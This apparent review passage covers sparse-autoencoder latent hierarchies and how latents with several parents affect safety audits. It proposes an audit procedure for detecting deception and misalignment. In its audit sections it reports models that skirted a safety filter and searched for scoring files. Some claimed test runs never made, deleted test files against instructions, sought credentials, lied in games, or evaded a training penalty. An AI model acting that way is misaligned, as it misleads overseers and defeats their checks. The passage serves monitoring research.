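Three parents of the "appellant" latent together scored 0.55 for how well they matched its contribution on new data. The best two scored 0.45, and the best single parent scored 0.25. Shen and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to interpret, so these numbers may not be typical.

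The score they use for this match also limits which hierarchies AG-SAE can find. It compares the child's contribution to the reconstruction with the sum of its parents' contributions:

score = 1 − E[‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖²] / E[‖z_c d_c‖²]

The averages cover tokens on which the child fires. In the toy model's faithful dictionary, the parent and child have perpendicular directions. If both fire with a strength of 1, the score is 1 − 2/1 = −1, so the method would reject a perfectly nested pair. If the child's direction also contains the parent's, as with w₁ + w₂ and w₁, the score rises to 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. AG-SAE therefore gives higher scores to children whose directions overlap with their parents', and the 65% of its latents that have neither parents nor children could still belong to a hierarchy of another kind.

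A better-controlled comparison would train AG-SAE twice with the same number of relations, once with a limit of one parent and once without. If the version without the limit predicted new data better, the extra parents would be the likely reason. Shen and colleagues report no such experiment.

None of these studies tests whether a language model computes with a parent concept. Shen and colleagues intervened on the latents that best represent the 26 first letters. Removing one of these latents changed the model's preference for the correct letter by 3.9 logits (the scores from which a model computes probabilities) on average, compared with 3.2 for a latent from an ordinary SAE. This shows that their individual latents have a stronger effect, but not that the model uses the relations in the graph.

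### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of tree-likeness measurements on language models in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, using activation vectors rather than SAE features. They ran 2,748 prompts about mathematics, code, common sense and factual accuracy through ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 quartets from the activation vectors of all the tokens and calculated one value of relative hyperbolicity. The ten models have 298 layers in total, which gave 818,904 measurements.

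Yang and colleagues found that middle layers look much less like a tree than final layers. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the median value was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers for all four kinds of prompt. In the final layer, it ranged from 0.549 for mathematics to 0.676 for code. The final-layer medians for Llama 3 8B Instruct were lower, between 0.405 and 0.448. They suggest that middle layers represent many kinds of relationship at once, whereas final layers compress them to predict the next token.

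These numbers can't come from the formula in the paper. The formula divides (s₃ − s₂)/2 by the largest distance, and the paper uses Euclidean distances, so the result can't exceed about 0.293. Every median in the paper's tables is higher than that. The lowest is 0.310, for the embedding layer of Qwen2.5 7B on factual prompts.

The doubled scale used in some papers, such as *EEG-Based Multimodal Learning via Hyperbolic Mixture-of-Curvature Experts* (2026), doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the Euclidean maximum on that scale is about 0.586, far below 0.995. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports values between 0.18 and 0.31 for an image model's features and about 0.3 for text embeddings, all of which are possible on the doubled scale.

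If the measure used squared distances and a doubled numerator, it could in principle reach 1. But a median of 0.995 would then require nearly every prompt to contain four tokens in an almost perfect square, with diagonals close to the largest distance between any two tokens. Such a pattern is hard to believe for thousands of unrelated prompts. The paper doesn't link to code that would show what the software calculated.

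The differences between layers and models may still reflect something real. On code prompts, the final-layer median was 0.676 for the base Qwen model and 0.438 for the version trained on code, and the gap remained when Yang and colleagues used cosine distances on code that each model had generated. But a lower value may not mean a better fit to a tree, because it is unclear what the number measures.

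The correct values could reverse the comparison between layers, because under the printed formula one token far from all the others can inflate the largest distance and make a layer look very tree-like.

Even a corrected version of this study would not show whether features form a hierarchy, because its tips are the tokens of a single prompt. A tree of the tokens in "the derivative of a polynomial" might reflect the phrase's grammar or word order. To test whether "derivative" and "polynomial" belong under "mathematics", the tips would have to be latents, or each concept's activations averaged over many texts.

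## What several parents mean for safety audits

A safety audit checks whether a language model deceives people, helps with dangerous work or behaves differently during tests. Auditors mostly read what the model writes, but some also examine its latents, because a model can represent a concept without mentioning it. If some of those latents have several parents, the difficulty this causes depends on whether the auditor wants to find, monitor or change a concept's latents.

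### How auditors use latents

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched SAE latents for the cause of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared GPT-4o before and after such training, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, and selected the ten with the strongest effect. Adding these directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the retrained models less misaligned. The most effective latent responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they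 call it the "toxic persona" latent.

The AI developer Anthropic used latents to monitor a model during training, according to its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested that model. An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting texts to choose latents for a fixed list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. Anthropic then sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found.

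Auditors also alter a model's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes attempts to inhibit the model's awareness of being tested. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic inhibited this awareness by subtracting directions computed from contrasting prompts rather than the decoder directions of latents. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse.

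Latents are one of several tools for looking inside a model. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists them alongside attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an output, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an audit that used natural language autoencoders, which also describe activations in words. In one transcript, the model wrote that a game strategy had won in its test runs, but the descriptions indicated that it had never run the test.

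For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Written descriptions do not rely on a hierarchy of latents, so the number of parents a latent has matters only for audits that use a dictionary.

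### What an auditor misses by assuming a tree

If a tree places "deceptive flattery" only under flattery, an auditor who lists everything below "deception" will not find the latent.

Training can favour latents with several parents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that if a colour and a shape often occur together, an SAE can use one active latent for "red triangle" instead of two for "red" and "triangle". The "red triangle" latent then belongs under both "red" and "triangle". Many safety concepts also combine an act with a subject, such as lying about a company's accounts.

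A single act can fall under several concepts, as in one episode from the Mythos Preview system card. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to leave an opening in the script and add a comment telling the user to supply the setting. As it wrote the comment, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations all fired, although the text mentioned none of these. These were separate latents, so the episode does not show that any one of them has several parents. But an auditor who monitored only one of the three concepts would have missed part of the evidence.

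A concept with several parents is also harder to remove. In the earlier example, deception supplied half of the squared length of the "deceptive flattery" direction. Removing that part leaves the other half, which includes the flattery part, and later layers may still detect the concept from it. A tree that places the latent only under deception gives the auditor no reason to check the flattery part.

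How the auditor removes the deception part also matters. Setting the general "deception" latent to zero has no effect if a more specific latent has absorbed it, because the general latent is already zero. Projection, which removes everything in the activation along a chosen direction, works whichever latent carries the deception part.

Even without these complications, reducing or increasing a latent may not have the same effect on the behaviour it is named after. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with an "unsafe and risky code" latent in a transcript where the model had searched for login credentials. Subtracting the latent's direction reduced the searching because the model kept to ordinary methods. Adding a moderate amount also reduced it, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

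An auditor who sees no active parent latent may also wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Absorption may have kept the parent from firing, or the dictionary may have no latent for the concept, in which case neither a tree nor a network can help the auditor find one. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. A tool that describes activations in words showed signs on about 10% of tokens that the model was thinking about a grader. Anthropic found no latent for this and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn one.

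### A worked example of recall

Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 deceptive passages and a dictionary with a general "deception" latent and 40 specific latents for different kinds of deception. Each specific latent fires on 25 of the passages, and no two fire on the same passage.

Deception is the only parent of 22 of the specific latents. Another 10 have a second parent, such as flattery or finance, and the tree places them under that parent instead. The last 8 have absorbed the general deception latent, so it does not fire when they do. Neither a tree nor a graph based on coverage connects these 8 to deception.

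| Specific latents | Number | Found with the tree | Found with a graph of all parents | Passages on which the general latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | 22 | 22 | 22 | 550 |
| Two parents, placed under the other one | 10 | 0 | 10 | 250 |
| Absorbed the general latent | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 22 (55%) | 32 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The tree misses 18 latents. Allowing several parents recovers 10 of them, but not the 8 lost to absorption. To tell the two kinds of miss apart, the auditor can check the tokens on which a missed latent fires. If the general latent also fires there, the tree has put the missed latent in the wrong place for this search. If the general latent doesn't fire but a probe detects deception, absorption is the likely cause.

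In monitoring, however, the general latent alone detects 800 of the 1,000 passages, and adding the 22 latents from the tree detects no more, because the general latent already fires on all of their passages. Absorption causes all 200 misses. Several parents therefore do not reduce detection if the auditor monitors a reliable general latent. If the auditor relies on the specific latents instead, perhaps because the general one also fires on crime novels, recall is 55% with the tree and 80% with the graph.

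Decoder directions may help find the 8 absorbing latents, since each contains part of the general latent's direction. Suppose a search for similar directions finds 5 of them along with 20 unrelated latents. Recall rises to 37/40, or 93%, but only 37 of the 57 latents on the list are relevant.

The similarity threshold has a large effect on the number of false matches, because the cosines of absorbing latents (0.05 to 0.15 in Gemma 2 2B) overlap with cosines that arise by chance. If random directions are a fair guide, a dictionary of 16,000 latents will contain about 130 with a cosine above 0.05 by chance, but probably none above 0.10. A threshold of 0.10 would therefore avoid nearly all false matches but lose many absorbing latents.

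### Latents labelled "deception"

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such latents directly in *The Secret Agenda* and found that most did not activate when models lied. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model plays a hidden leader, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It would probably lose the game if it told the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

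They then examined latents from Gemma Scope that had automatically generated labels. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably, so an auditor who checked only latents labelled as deception would have missed it.

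We would expect this if the relevant latent belonged under both secrecy and deception, but inaccurate labels would have the same effect. A latent may also respond to text about lying but not to the model's own lies. Anthropic's monitoring had the opposite problem. Some latents fired only because the model was reading or writing fiction about the concept, and the pipeline had to discard those transcripts. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not compare the latents with a probe, so we cannot tell from their results which of these explanations apply.

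Steering did not stop the lies either. The team adjusted more than 100 latents with labels related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying even with the latents at their minimum values. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering itself worked. The lies may depend on latents with other labels, or on a combination of latents. Turning down all the candidate latents at once and comparing the result with projection along a probe's direction would help to decide between these explanations.

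A second experiment had more success with latents chosen without regard to their labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. In plots of the latents' activations, responses that made the trade clustered separately from refusals. But the latents that differed most between the two groups included ones for trading transactions, securities regulation and quantity fields in data. These may reflect the subject of the response or the act of placing an order, not dishonesty. The researchers also did not test the separation on held-out cases. They call their findings preliminary, and some models in the game had as few as two trials.

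### Persona latents and misalignment

The latents behind emergent misalignment do not fall under one obvious heading. Wang and colleagues' ten latents include one for a toxic persona, but also ones for sarcastic advice, satire, understatement, scathing reviews and conflict in fiction. A tree organised by subject or tone could easily place most of these under humour or storytelling, far from any branch about safety.

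The latents also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the satire latent made it give false answers. When the researchers measured several kinds of misbehaviour in the retrained models, no model's pattern matched the one produced by any single latent. An auditor who treated the toxic persona as the parent of all misalignment and looked only for its effects would miss some of the misbehaviour.

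The ten decoder directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but they are not copies of a single direction. The study did not test whether the latents' activations are nested, so it does not establish that any latent has several parents. But it shows that latents with quite different meanings can produce the same broad problem.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar mixture in other models. Training on bad answers strengthened latents for manipulation, sarcasm, roleplay and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened latents for refusals, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the latents with the largest changes had no clear connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. An auditor who searches only under safety headings could therefore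 miss roleplay and sarcasm, while one who ranks latents only by how much they changed would have to read many irrelevant ones.

Suppressing particular latents can leave other routes to this misalignment open. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to identify latents linked to misalignment and penalizes the model for using them during training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model got around this penalty after a second pass through the training data. A penalty on the direction of a personality trait failed in a similar way, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

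The same paper used projection to remove a whole subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, and misalignment did not return on a second pass. The two penalties may have failed because the concept has several parents, or because many interchangeable directions carry a single concept. The success of projection suggests that an auditor can sometimes block the routes together without knowing how they relate.

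### Latents on biosecurity text

An auditor may find different latents related to a dangerous subject depending on the text used. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found that its graphs for web text and for biosecurity questions shared some structure, but that each also had some of its own. An auditor who maps latents on web text alone could therefore miss relations that appear only in technical biology.

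The links in these graphs have no direction, so they do not show which latents are parents or how many parents each latent has. They are still useful for choosing which latents to examine next.

Requiring very stable links could hinder an auditor looking for a rare hazard. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, which used only web text, found just 302 links that appeared in all 30 of its samples. These links joined small groups of latents that mostly concerned grammar, such as possessive pronouns and the phrase "has been". Links between latents for a dangerous laboratory technique could fail the same test because the technique, unlike common words, may be missing from most samples. Collecting more text about the hazard is likely to help more than raising the stability threshold.

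### When an auditor does not need a hierarchy

If the auditor has labelled examples of the concept, a supervised probe may be enough. Martin-Linares and Ling cite results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, in which simple classifiers trained on a model's raw activations often matched or outperformed SAE latents. A probe for deception is trained directly on deceptive and honest examples. As long as those examples include deceptive flattery, it makes no difference whether "deceptive flattery" has one parent or two.

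Probes, too, may miss kinds of deception that their labels leave out, and they can learn the wording of the examples instead of the concept. Anthropic trained a direction to detect awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with written descriptions of the same model's activations. Martin-Linares and Ling consider finding concepts without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs, and a good map of the latents is also most useful for this task.

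A single latent can also sometimes be enough to detect misalignment. In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation separated misaligned models from aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, since the activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad. The misalignment score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the latent using some of the same misaligned models. Still, they did not need a hierarchy to find or use it.

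Latents can also be useful for changing a concept without knowing its parents. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partly suppressing latents controlled concepts more precisely than working with the model's own units.

Auditors also have good reason to keep the tree as an index. The standard HSAE that Luo and colleagues trained has 30,720 latents, including 2,048 at the top level and about 5,700 at lower levels that have no parent. An auditor can start with these two groups, which total about 7,800 latents or roughly a quarter of the collection, and then open only the relevant branches. This starting set includes the latents that did not fit the tree.

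A cross-reference is enough to record a latent's second parent, like listing a library book under two subjects. In the recall example, adding cross-references for 10 latents would raise recall from 55% to 80% without changing the tree. When few latents have a second parent, a tree with cross-references is easier to use than a full network. If most latents needed cross-references, the tree would save little work.

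### An audit procedure

The following procedure treats the hierarchy as a way to find candidates and uses labelled cases to check them:

1. **Define the concept and set cases aside.** The examples should include text that only mentions the concept, such as a news report about fraud, so that the auditor can measure false alarms. At least one kind of case should play no part in choosing latents or training the probe. For deception, this could be lies told in games.

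2. **Collect descendants through every parent.** The auditor chooses starting latents by how they respond to the examples, not by their labels, and follows the arrows down to more specific latents. A latent belongs on the list if any path leads to it from the starting concept. Going up to a second parent and down again would add unrelated latents, such as "heartfelt flattery" in a search for deception.

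3. **Check each descendant against the starting concept.** High coverage at each step does not guarantee high coverage overall. Suppose "deception" fires on 900 of 1,000 "manipulation" tokens, and "manipulation" fires on 90 of 100 "guilt-tripping" tokens. Those 90 could all be among the 100 manipulation tokens on which "deception" is silent.

4. **Add the nearest latents by decoder direction and by activation.** Decoder directions can reveal absorbed children, while activations can reveal latents that work together. Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped latents that fired together on a handful of prompts. Removing the group for a country, or for a relation such as "capital city", changed the model's answers in predictable ways. The auditor should run both searches on shuffled activations or random directions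 as well, to estimate how many matches occur by chance.

5. **Compare the list with a probe on the held-out cases.** Both should have the same false-alarm rate, such as 1%, because either can reach high recall by flagging almost everything. Cases that only the probe detects may point to absorption or a missing latent. Cases that only the latents detect may point to a gap in the probe's training examples.

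6. **Repeat the search with other seeds and widths.** Individual latents often change, so it is more useful to compare how many held-out cases each dictionary detects. Keeping only latents that persist could discard the important ones. Martin-Linares and Ling distilled a dictionary of about 65,000 latents to 197 that persisted through the last two rounds of selection, but they selected latents for their contribution to predicting the next token. A latent for a rare danger could easily fail that test.

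7. **Test any change on the final model.** The auditor should steer with the whole list as well as with single latents, use several strengths in both directions, and compare the results with projection along the probe's direction. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so a result from an earlier version may not hold.

The report should give the share of held-out cases detected, the false-alarm rate and the number of cases. If the list detects all 100 held-out cases, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. That estimate applies only to cases like those in the sample, not to kinds of deception the auditor did not think to include.

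Coverage should appear next to the graph's conflict rate, here the share of the concept's linked latents that have a parent outside the concept. In the worked example, the conflict rate is 31% (10 of 32), and following only one parent per latent lowers the recall of latents from 80% to 55%. Another concept with the same conflict rate might lose almost no recall because the tree happens to place its two-parent latents in the part the auditor searches. Readers therefore need both recall figures, not just the conflict rate, to see how much recall is lost by using the tree for the concept under audit.
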